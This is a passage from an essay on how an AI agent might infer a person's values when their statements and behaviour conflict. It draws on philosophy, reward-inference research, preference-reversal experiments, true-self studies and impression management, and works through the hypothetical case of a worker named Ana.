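Arpaly is asking who deserves praise, while a value model has to represent bad values as well as good ones. Readers side with Huck's feelings partly because they know slavery is wrong. Goebbels's principles were terrible, but they were a better guide to what he valued than his moments of pity were. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* (2020) is about people who do wrong by following a mistaken judgment. Suppose Huck had turned Jim in on principle, against everything he felt. If his true values lay only in his feelings for Jim, and people were responsible only for conduct that expresses their true values, he wouldn't be responsible for the betrayal. That is hard to accept, which suggests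 a principle somebody acts on is also part of what they value.

### People who fall short of what they profess

Arpaly's student behaves better than his principles, but many people behave worse than theirs. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel invents Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. Daniel argues the point with his uncle and makes a policy of tipping generously. But he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, and he corners a busser at a diner to tell him that clearing tables is just as valuable as writing philosophy. Another character, Kennedy, sincerely says that money doesn't matter much above a basic income, though her choices and emotional reactions suggest otherwise.

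Some philosophers would say that Daniel believes what he judges to be true, and that the rest is habit. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that in such cases neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether the person believes it. Believing something involves dispositions to speak, feel and act in certain ways, and Daniel has only some of them. Similarly, if a computer crashes only after a print job, its owner would do better to explain that than to call it stable or unstable. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) extends the account to attitudes in general, including desiring and loving, so it should cover valuing too. A value model built this way might record that Kennedy will turn down overtime when she has plans, but gets upset when a friend earns more.

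In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom suggests that a person's confidence in a belief may change with the situation. Someone who says that death is not bad may become much less sure of it when death is close. An agent would then need to know which situation its next decision resembles.

Schwitzgebel thinks the facts leave open how to classify someone like Daniel, and for openly practical reasons he prefers a classification that draws attention to how people live. A defender of the considered account can agree, and answer that an agent has a particular job. If Daniel's agent pays the restaurant bill, it should tip generously, because that is his policy and he is trying to live up to it. It shouldn't imitate his condescension. But the busser who wants to know how Daniel will treat him should go by Daniel's past behavior.

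### First thoughts, reflective judgment and public profession

Trusting what people say can mean trusting their first thoughts, their judgment after reflection, or what they profess in public. The arguments mostly support trusting reflective judgment.

Watson explains why first thoughts are unreliable. A desire can distort a person's judgment, so that they call something worthwhile only while they want it and regret this afterwards. Alcohol can have a similar effect. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a remark made in anger as evidence of a lasting value. It should still act on first thoughts in small matters, such as a request for tea.

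What people say about their values in public has the least support, because nothing in Frankfurt or Watson implies that people tell an audience what they would conclude on their own. A public promise still matters, because it gives other people a claim on the person who made it. If somebody has pledged a tenth of their income to a charity, their agent should take the pledge seriously even if they made it to impress a colleague, but it shouldn't infer from the pledge that they are generous.

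Reflective judgment fits Watson's definition of a value closely. It fits Frankfurt's theory a little less well, since he says people can have the will they want without forethought. Some people are kind and want to be, but have never put it into words. On reflection, they may discover a value they already live by, but an agent shouldn't assume they lack it just because they have never mentioned it.

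Ana's memoir is partly considered judgment and partly public declaration. Her agent can't tell from the text how much of it she would stand by in private, but it can ask her, preferably when her manager isn't waiting for an answer. If she says she wants her weekends back, the agent should decline the next shift despite the eight acceptances. If she says she will keep working weekends until the school fees are paid, it should accept, and the memoir may still be sincere.

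## The case for combining the two sources

The two views above disagree about which source to trust when words and conduct conflict, but an agent may not have to choose between them. When a patient says she feels fine and the thermometer reads 39.5, her doctor looks for the condition that best explains both, knowing that patients play down their symptoms and that thermometers can be faulty.

On this third view, a person's values influence both what they say and what they do, but so do many other things. Ana's memoir was shaped by her values and by her idea of what her relatives would think of it, while the shifts she took also depended on her rent and her manager. Since her values can't be read directly from either source, the agent should estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if she valued one thing or the other, and combine the estimates.

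### Reward-rational choice

The best-known formula for doing this comes from robotics. People teach robots what they want in many ways, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, giving instructions, pushing the robot's arm aside or switching it off. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that one formula could cover most of these if we treat each as a choice from a set of options. People often don't notice they are choosing, but someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and someone who lined up the shoes by the front door could have left them in a heap.

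The formula gives the probability of an act, given the person's values:

P(act) = exp(β × reward of the act) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The reward is a number that measures how good an act's result would be by the person's own values. Exp is the exponential function, which is always positive and grows quickly. The options are everything the person could have done, including what they did. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option by those values.

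Suppose one of two options has a reward 1 higher than the other. When β is 0, the person picks at random, so they choose the better option 50 percent of the time. This rises to 73 percent when β is 1 and 95 percent when β is 3. A person with a negative β tends to pick the worse option.

An agent can't calculate the reward of a sentence, so the method also needs a rule, called the grounding, that links each option to what it would bring about. The instruction "Avoid the rug" is linked to all the routes that stay off the rug. The options the person didn't choose also matter. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put.

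Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. The formula follows if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average and assume nothing else about them. Researchers still use it, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions.

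### What β and the options mean for a memoir and a log

In a memoir, Ana's options are the things she could have written. If almost nobody would publish the sentence "money came first", she had few real alternatives to writing that family came first, so her claim is weak evidence of what she values.

The reward is harder to specify for a memoir than for an instruction to a robot, because a sentence in a memoir isn't a request for anything. Ana may have wanted to be honest, to please her mother or to sell copies. She had months to revise, which suggests a high β, but careful drafting only makes her more likely to achieve whatever she wanted. If she wanted readers to like her, that care makes the memoir a worse guide to her values. An agent can include the readers' approval in the reward, or use a low β and treat their influence as noise. The low β is cruder, because audiences tend to push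 people in predictable directions.

β can change from one line of a log to the next. For example, someone who compares washing machines for three weeks is choosing more reliably than someone who taps on a video at two in the morning. The available options also change, and a log like Ana's usually doesn't record them.

A difference in β can make words and conduct seem to conflict when the preference behind them is the same. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) looks at experiments that measure people's preference between two lotteries in two ways, by asking them to choose one and by asking what each is worth to them. When the two methods differ in how many people favor the safer lottery, it calls the inconsistency "apparent". Suppose everybody prefers the safer lottery by a reward of 1 in both tasks, but β is 2 when they choose and only 0.2 when they put a value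 on each lottery. Then 88 percent will choose the safer lottery, but only 55 percent will value it more highly.

### Estimating β

Many systems set β to 1 for every kind of evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated it separately for each kind. They gave simulated people a known goal, measured how reliably those people pursued it, and used the resulting β to infer goals that the software had not been given. They also ran a study with real people. The estimated β gave better results than the default, even when people's mistakes were systematic rather than random.

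They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose Ana chooses an option whose reward, by her own values, is 1 lower than the alternative's. An agent that sets β at 1 gives this choice a probability of 27 percent and treats it as an ordinary lapse. With β at 5, the probability is under 1 percent, so the agent will conclude that she must have different values. If the agent sets β too low for someone who chooses reliably, her true values still fit the evidence as well as any others, and the agent is only less sure of them.

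In the same study, asking people to compare two options was more informative than watching them do the task if they acted erratically, but less informative if they acted reliably.

To estimate Ana's β, her agent needs cases where it already knows what she wants, and her statements could provide some. If she says she wants the cheapest train to her sister's, the agent can check how often she books it when she is in a hurry. That would show how far to trust her other hurried bookings, but it probably wouldn't show how far to trust her replies to her manager.

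### Ana's case in numbers

Suppose the agent starts out thinking Ana is equally likely to put family or money first. It estimates that she would write that family comes first with probability 0.9 if she puts family first and 0.6 if she puts money first. It treats her record of accepting shifts as a single piece of evidence, which it would expect to see with probability 0.1 if she puts family first and 0.5 if she puts money first. All these numbers are invented.

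family first: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045

money first: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.150

chance that family comes first = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.150) ≈ 23 percent

The memoir alone would have raised the chance from 50 to 60 percent, and the shifts alone would have lowered it to 17 percent. The shifts change the estimate more because they are five times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, while the memoir is only one and a half times as likely. The agent therefore doesn't need a general rule that conduct is stronger evidence than words.

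Now suppose the agent learns that Ana's manager cuts the hours of anyone who turns down a weekend. Even someone who put family first might accept most shifts under this threat, so the agent raises the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.4. The chance that family comes first is now 55 percent, although Ana's words and conduct haven't changed.

That figure is probably too high, because it leaves the other probability at 0.5. A threat to cut Ana's hours should also influence her if she puts money first, since the penalty is lost pay. With β at 1, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 implies that the threat lowers the reward of refusing by about 1.8. The same reduction would raise 0.5 to about 0.86, making the chance that family comes first 41 percent.

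Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the two sources are independent once we know Ana's values. If we already knew what she valued, we would learn nothing more about her shifts from the memoir. This assumption would be false if she wrote the sentence because she felt guilty about working weekends. She might then have written it whatever her values were, in which case the memoir would add no evidence about them.

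| What the agent assumes | Memoir: if family first / if money first | Shifts: if family first / if money first | Chance that family comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana could refuse freely | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 23% |
| The penalty matters only if family comes first | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 55% |
| The penalty matters equally either way | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.86 | 41% |
| She could refuse freely, and guilt explains the memoir | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 17% |

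The shifts may not be independent either. Suppose the agent treated each one as separate evidence, with a 0.5 chance that Ana accepts if family comes first and 0.8 if money does. If she accepted eighty shifts out of a hundred, the agent would put the chance that family comes first at less than one in a hundred million. That estimate would be far too low if she accepted them all for the same reason, such as finding it hard to refuse her manager.

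Jeon and colleagues point out that independence can also fail when people can choose how to communicate. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, that choice is itself informative. Similarly, if Ana's agent summarizes her values and she leaves a mistake in place, her silence is some evidence that she agrees, but only if she read the summary.

### When the agent imagines the wrong options

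The penalty changed the result because the agent had been wrong about Ana's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

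They then simulated people moving through small grid worlds and gave the robot various wrong assumptions about which routes the person could take. These errors usually didn't change what the robot did next. But some led to much worse results, especially when the robot's set of possible options included an excellent one that the person didn't have and also left out some that they did. In the worst case, the person picks the best option they have, but it is the worst in the robot's set, so the robot infers the opposite of the person's real values.

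Ana's agent could make this mistake if it assumed that she could refuse without losing anything, when each refusal would have lost her hours of work that pay for her children's food.

### Values and errors of planning

Even with better information about the options, we can't tell from Ana's choices whether she cares a great deal and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully. In the formula, β and the rewards appear only multiplied together, so if we double all of her rewards and halve her β, every probability stays the same. The probabilities also stay the same if we reverse the sign of both.

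In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the problem isn't limited to this formula. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions.

Suppose Ana always takes whichever option pays more. She may love money and plan perfectly, or she may hate money and plan so badly that she always does what she least wants. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because she would behave identically in every situation either way. Her behavior is compatible with any values at all, because some way of planning would ignore those values and produce the same actions.

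This holds even if the agent can predict everything Ana will do. It might predict every reply she would send her manager and still not know whether it should send the same reply for her. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes a related distinction between a person's underlying commitments and the process that produces their answers, and treats imitating someone's responses as a different goal from learning what they believe.

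Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the values and the planner. They proved that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. The perfectly wrong planner with reversed values, for example, needs little more than two extra minus signs. They also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of a person would have to be much longer. It would have to include details such as how far hearing an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine.

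An agent can reasonably rule out that Ana always does what she least wants. But it would still have to choose between an Ana who wants money and plans well and an Ana who wants weekends at home and can't say no to her manager in person. Both are ordinary people. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker, in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better.

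People make such judgments all the time, and often agree. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had set. A model based on continuous Bayesian updating matched participants' predictions better than the alternatives did. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute everyday agreement to shared normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observed behavior alone.

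Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, presents the same result for a wider audience. According to an introductory note there, machine learning could not work out a person's biases and rewards at the same time "without more assumptions." *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both at once, with language models as the decision-makers, but it starts with prior probabilities for each. It also notes that the two kinds of explanation can trade off against each other. When both fit the data equally well, the estimate depends on the priors.

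### Whether statements can supply the missing assumption

It seems the agent could ask Ana. Suppose she says that she keeps accepting shifts and then wishing she hadn't. If she is six times as likely to say this when family comes first for her as when it doesn't, the probability that it does rises from the original 23 percent to 64 percent. That one remark would change the estimate more than the whole memoir, because it bears directly on whether accepting the shifts was a mistake.

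But speaking is also behavior. An Ana with reversed values and a perfectly wrong planner would say the same words as the ordinary Ana, so the theorem applies to a record of words and actions just as it does to a record of actions alone. Her words can help only if the agent already assumes something about them, for example that people who calmly express regret have usually made a mistake.

Armstrong discusses this assumption in *Normative assumptions* and argues against going further and relying on everything people say about their values, because people lie, leave things out and have biases. A developer could train software to discount false statements, but people would have to label which statements were false, so the developer would still be relying on what people say.

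Armstrong also argues that calling something a bias depends on a view of what matters. Most people agree that it is a bias to offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. Offering more because of a compliment from the seller seems less clearly a mistake. And if the exchange will be broadcast, he thinks it is perfectly rational for buyers to respond to how the seller treats them. The price changes in all three cases, but we think that people care about being insulted in public and not about random numbers.

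The same question arises if Ana refuses shifts by text but accepts them in person. Saying yes in person could be a weakness she would like to overcome, or a courtesy she thinks people owe each other face to face. Her log can't show which it is, and she seems better placed than anyone else to say.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that a person's own assessment can settle the matter, because such assessments aren't stable. People describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. In one experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. People also fail to notice some of their own biases. These are good reasons not to rely on a single answer. An agent could ask Ana at different times and in different words, and treat her answers as evidence with a β of their own. The answers would be useful as long as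 they were right more often than wrong.

I think statements can supply the missing assumption on these terms, but the combined view is then less neutral than it appears. Although it weighs words and conduct by the same formula, it relies on the premise that people have some authority to say which of their acts were mistakes. That premise comes from the case for the considered account.

### Behavior latticing

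The formula also compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Ana's agent considered two, but Ana might be working weekends to pay school fees. Suppose this third hypothesis gives the memoir a probability of 0.9 and the shifts 0.7, and that all three hypotheses start equally likely. The school-fees hypothesis then has a probability of 62 percent, while money-first has 29 percent and the original family-first hypothesis has 9 percent. Adding this hypothesis changes the answer more than any of the earlier adjustments to the numbers did.

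*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a way to generate such hypotheses. The software starts with screenshots of a person's computer, as General User Models do, and a language model writes observations about what the person did and seemed to feel. The model then groups observations from the same day that contradict each other, are in tension or recur, and writes a hypothesis about the motive behind each group, which the paper calls an insight. It then repeats the process with the insights from several days to separate lasting motives from those that appear only in certain settings.

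In one example, Amy asks ChatGPT to make part of a research paper more theoretically grounded, then rejects the result as too pretentious. The software infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible, which explains both the request and the rejection. Averaging the two would instead suggest that she likes moderately theoretical prose.

One observation can support different insights, depending on what else has been observed about the person. Someone who keeps busy with administrative tasks may be taking on too much if they have also volunteered for extra work in the lab. If they have several urgent projects unfinished, they may be using the tasks to put those off.

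Unlike the formula, latticing doesn't require anyone to specify a β or a set of options. The language model instead infers motives using unstated assumptions about which ones are plausible. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The instructions also require at least three insights from each set of observations, which may lead the model to report tensions that aren't there.

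### How well the insights hold up

In the first evaluation, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Half the statements were insights, and half came from General User Models. Participants gave 174 ratings. On whether a statement revealed something important about who they were and not just what they did, the insights averaged 1.17 and the General User Model statements −0.37. The General User Model statements scored higher on accuracy, with an average of 1.72 compared with 1.30 for the insights.

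Zhao and colleagues conclude that the insights are deeper and no less accurate, which slightly overstates their results. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on their main test (p = 0.08), but it was on a second test, which uses the ranks of the differences (p = 0.04). Guesses about motives are likely to be less accurate than statements about which timer app somebody uses. Participants still tended to agree with the guesses, which is the more useful finding.

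The participants' agreement doesn't prove that the insights were right, since people can be wrong about their own motives. Eight of the nine participants were graduate students in computer science, and the ninth was a research assistant. They rated only statements about themselves, so the evaluation can't show how many of the insights would have seemed just as true of their peers.

The second evaluation tested Dawn, an agent that uses the insights to decide how to help. Twelve other people, all students, rated 140 proposed actions across 35 of their own tasks. Dawn proposed half of the actions, and a version that had information about the task but not about the person's motives proposed the rest. For one student's report on AI and social media, the version without motives offered an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched between apps more often when she felt unsure of her work, so it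 offered to divide the report into small steps with scheduled breaks.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Dawn's actions 4.60 on average for addressing their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the other version's. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. So knowing about motives seems to have helped with longer-term needs without reducing immediate usefulness. But the study didn't include a version that asked participants what they needed, which would have been a harder comparison. Proposing an action is also easier than carrying it out. When the agents attempted a sample of the actions, they completed 72 percent, and participants thought the quality was mediocre.

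Some of the errors came from too little data. One student said the insights described who she was at that moment, because the software had monitored her only during spring break. Another found some of the insights "dramatized".

A third participant received an insight that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that the cooking was harming him.

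## The case that there is no single set of values to find

An agent that trusts Ana's log, her memoir or a weighted mixture of the two assumes that both reflect one set of values. The formula for combining evidence makes this assumption explicit by giving Ana a single reward function. The fourth view rejects the assumption, holding that people show different priorities to different audiences and that in many choices they have no preference until something makes them form one. If that is right, the question of which source shows Ana's real values has no answer.

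### Goffman's performers

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1959) described social life in the language of the theater. He used "part" or "routine" for a pattern of action that a person can repeat on other occasions. When someone plays the same part to the same audience several times, a social relationship is likely to arise. Thompson (2016), summarizing the book, explains that people support their performance with a front, made up of setting, appearance and manner, and drop the act back stage. They usually perform in teams, which keep secrets to protect the show. For example, Ana and her colleagues might complain about weekend work in the break room and then all tell the manager they don't mind.

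The break room has an audience too, so what people say there may not be what they really think. A colleague who enjoyed weekend shifts, for example, might keep quiet about it. Goffman thought that the self, "as a performed character", was "a dramatic effect". On this account, the scene produces the character, so people do not arrive with it already formed.

Goffman was describing the character, though, and the performer may still have aims that last from one scene to the next, such as keeping a job. His account gives an agent good reason to doubt that any one performance reveals a person's values, but it doesn't prove that the performer has none. It also differs from the complaint that people distort their public profiles. Researchers can measure that distortion, but Goffman's account would apply even if every profile were sincere.

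### A preference reversal in numbers

Experiments on gambling raise a more direct doubt about preferences. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

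safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one imaginary bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73 percent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

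Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about a similar pair, with payoffs in points. He had chosen the safer bet all three times, yet his final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the long shot. Suppose he would also buy at these prices. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the same person could repeat the trades.

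Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to differences in how people price bets and how they choose between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the amount they could win has less influence.

Noise could produce some of this pattern, as it can when β differs between two tasks. But students choosing almost at random should have felt nearly indifferent, and these students rated the strength of their preferences at almost 3 out of 4 on average. Their ratings were just as high when they reversed their preferences. Slovic's review *The Construction of Preference* reports that economists who tried to discredit the finding still got reversals, even with special incentives and many other controls.

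One experiment Slovic describes bears more directly on values. People chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said what each was worth to them in cash. Forty-one percent chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. The proposed explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the reasons for clean air seem nobler, while being asked for a price makes them think of what computers cost. An agent could conclude that such a person values the environment more than technology, or the reverse, depending on whether it asked for a choice or a price, and neither conclusion is obviously mistaken. Slovic points out that calling a bet overpriced doesn't imply that the choice shows the "true" preference.

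Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences when somebody asks for them, mainly for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He borrows a joke about a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. Someone who has bought the same coffee for ten years probably does have a preference. Preference reversals also disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though people may have learned from the penalties to be consistent without uncovering a preference they already had.

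### Value Faces

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, measured something like the parts Goffman says people play. Their software reads a person's chat histories and builds a separate profile of the ten Schwartz values for each relationship. Each profile describes what they call demonstrated values, the values the person expresses in that relationship.

The software starts a new conversation wherever more than two hours pass between messages. A language model then rates how strongly the person expresses each value in each conversation, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5, or records that there is no evidence. It also gives two scores from 0 to 100. Insight is how useful the conversation is for judging the person's values, and confidence is how clearly it shows the value in question. The profile averages the ratings using these weights:

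weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight / 100) × confidence / 100

Suppose Ana and her sister have a long conversation about their mother's operation, and the model rates Ana's benevolence at 5, with insight and confidence both at 90. A curt exchange about parking gets a 2, with insight at 20 and confidence at 50. The two conversations have weights of 0.83 and 0.18, so Ana's weighted average for benevolence toward her sister is about 4.5, while a plain average would be 3.5.

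Eighteen people, with a median age of 19.5, supplied 79 chat logs. Koo and colleagues built the profiles from 70 percent of the conversations, then used them to guess which relationship each held-out conversation came from, based only on the value ratings. They were right 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent for random guessing. The odds of a correct match were twice what chance would give (odds ratio 2.00). Since nearly two-thirds of the matches were wrong, one person's profiles must also overlap a good deal.

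Before seeing their results, participants in the second test said whether they showed more of a given value toward one person or group than toward another. Their answers tended to agree with the software. The odds of a participant agreeing more strongly were 78 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in the difference the software had inferred (odds ratio 1.78). Among answers that weren't neutral, 71.2 percent matched the software's direction. The questions covered the largest differences for each person, so agreement about subtler ones could be lower.

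In interviews, participants often explained the differences by what a relationship required of them. One participant had led a group project and been an ordinary member of another, and his messages were rated higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led. Another scored high on achievement in a group about finishing video games as fast as possible, because that was what the group discussed. Some ratings were wrong. The model took a joke about *The Exorcist* literally, and it had no record of one participant's important phone conversations with his father.

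A project leader who gives orders in one group and helps out in the other may have the same values in both, so the odds ratios show only that people express different values in different relationships, not that they hold different ones. Koo and colleagues don't claim more than this. They refuse to rank the profiles by how "authentic" they are, either against each other or against a general values questionnaire. They also warn against automatically treating what people express as a noisy measure of an underlying trait, which is how the combined view treats it. One participant thought the values that varied most described how she treated different people, and the ones that stayed the same described her.

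### Who decides which self is the true one

Psychologists have found that judgments about who someone really is depend partly on what the observer approves of. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) showed that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behavior they consider morally good. For example, they tend to credit a man's true self if he becomes a loving father, but blame a more superficial part of him if he becomes a deadbeat father. A developer who feels sure that one source shows the real person may be making the same kind of judgment.

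In one study, participants read about a man whose considered belief conflicted with his feelings. Some read that he accepted homosexuality on reflection but felt strong distaste for it. Others read that he was attracted to men but had concluded that homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to count his belief as part of his true self when it was accepting but not when it was disapproving, while conservatives did the reverse. Neither group consistently treated his reflective belief or his feelings as his true self.

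*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans and confirmed both findings. The general preference for good changes was weaker than in the original, but the influence of the observer's politics was much stronger, with an effect size of 0.35 compared with 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same thing happens when people judge what somebody values. In an experiment reported in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), 54 students read about a man who sometimes gives in to a pull he wishes would stop. In one version, he believes in racial equality but feels a pull toward discrimination. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, he believes in discrimination but feels a pull toward equality. Watson would say that the man doesn't value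 what pulls him in either version. But the students were more willing to say that he valued equality in the second version than that he valued discrimination in the first, with average ratings of 4.4 and 6.6 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). Readers who think Huck's loyalty to Jim shows what he really values may be responding partly to the fact that loyalty was right.

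A developer who trusts Ana's memoir over her log may likewise be choosing family over money. One way to check is to imagine the contents swapped, so that the memoir says her career came first and the log shows her leaving work early for every school play. If the developer would then trust the log, the choice did not depend on which kind of evidence is better. A language model that looks for people's real motives could have the same bias because it learns from what people write, though these experiments tested only people. When software told a student that cooking with friends was bad for him, it had added a view of what he ought to care about.

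Strohminger, Knobe and Newman conclude in *The True Self* that the true self is a fiction. What people count as part of it depends on their own values, and they will say that someone is good deep down even when all the evidence is against it. These are strong reasons for a developer to drop the idea of a true self, but weaker reasons to give up on identifying what a person values. Football fans see more fouls by the other team, but that bias doesn't mean fouls aren't real. An agent can ask whether somebody treats honesty as important across many situations without deciding who that person is deep down.

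### Stability over the years

The best reply to the fourth view is that people's answers about their values change rather slowly. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave 270 people in their twenties a Portrait Values Questionnaire three times at four-year intervals. They measured rank-order stability, which is high when the people who care most about a value at one time still care most about it later. The correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, where 1 is perfect stability. Short questionnaires are noisy, which lowers these correlations, so the values themselves are probably more stable.

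Teenagers' values change more. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over three years. When each teenager's whole profile was compared with their earlier one, the average correlation was 0.66, but it was only 0.45 after removing what teenagers have in common. An agent that described a typical teenager's values could therefore seem to know a particular teenager quite well.

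Values also change in an orderly way. In four studies that followed people over time, *The Structure of Value Change* found that conflicting values move in opposite directions. When people come to care more about stimulation, for example, they tend to care less about security. This pattern would be odd if people made up their priorities afresh each time a researcher asked.

A follower of Goffman could answer that people filling in a questionnaire play the same part to the same audience each time. But *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings of someone's values were no less stable over three years than that person's own. This makes it less likely that people are just repeating a favorite description of themselves, although their friends may have been watching the same performance for years.

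Stability over time is also compatible with variation between relationships. If Ana scored 4.5 for benevolence with her sister and 3 with her manager every year for a decade, both her average and the gap between the two scores would be stable.

So the claim that there is nothing to find is too strong, at least for the broad priorities of adults. A weaker version still holds, because Ana may have put family before money for years and still have no settled view of what a Saturday in March is worth. An agent also can't avoid the problem by using whichever profile matches the conversation. Ana's manager is offering the shift, and her messages to him would suggest accepting it, but her family would bear much of the burden.

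### Helping people form a preference

If Ana has no settled view, a question alone may not produce a useful one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, make this argument about shopping agents, which are typically designed for users who know what they want and only need to be asked. They divide product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, when asked. For an experience feature, people need to see examples before they know what they want. For a credence feature, such as fabric when the two options are unfamiliar, they need an explanation before they can have a view.

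In a study with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases where they had asked for examples and 75 percent where they had asked for an explanation. The study counted any answer, so it can't show whether participants would have given the same one a week later.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models with simulated shoppers. Each model could talk with a shopper for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the shopper chose among them using only the features it had learned to care about. No model led shoppers to the right item more than 56 percent of the time in any of the three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but 27.6 percent of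 the time when it had to help the shopper develop them. The models could search well enough, but the shoppers learned too little from the conversations about what they wanted. Newer models may do better.

However, the simulated shoppers had a target item from the beginning and never changed their minds about a feature. In a passage Slovic quotes, he and two colleagues compare people who design surveys of environmental values to architects rather than archaeologists, because they help to build the values they measure. The agent in this test was more like an archaeologist, because its job was to uncover a preference that already existed.

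An explanation can shape a real person's preference as well as reveal it. Slovic describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that doctors who help construct a patient's preferences by giving information should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An agent that explained only the features its provider's products do well on would not meet that standard, even if every explanation were true.

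Ana's agent could show her what the next three months of weekend shifts would pay and which family plans they would displace, then ask how many she wants to work. She might give an answer she had never given before, in her memoir or to her manager. The agent should act on her answer but also record what it showed her, because she might have chosen a different number if it had shown her other facts.

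## How an audience shapes what people say about themselves

Ana might tell her agent that she wants two weekend shifts a month, her manager that she would be happy with four, and her mother that she is giving them up. Each answer suits its listener, and each may be partly true. Psychologists call people's efforts to control how others see them, whether deliberate or habitual, impression management. An agent that learns from what people say has to determine when this effort is strongest, how far it distorts the facts, and whether a distorted account can still reveal something about the speaker's values.

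### Wanting to make an impression, and choosing which one

*Impression Management* (Leary and Kowalski, 1990) reviews the research and divides impression management into two components. Impression motivation is how much someone wants to control what others think of them. Impression construction is how they decide which impression to make and how to make it. A job applicant may badly want to impress and still have to choose whether to seem brilliant or dependable.

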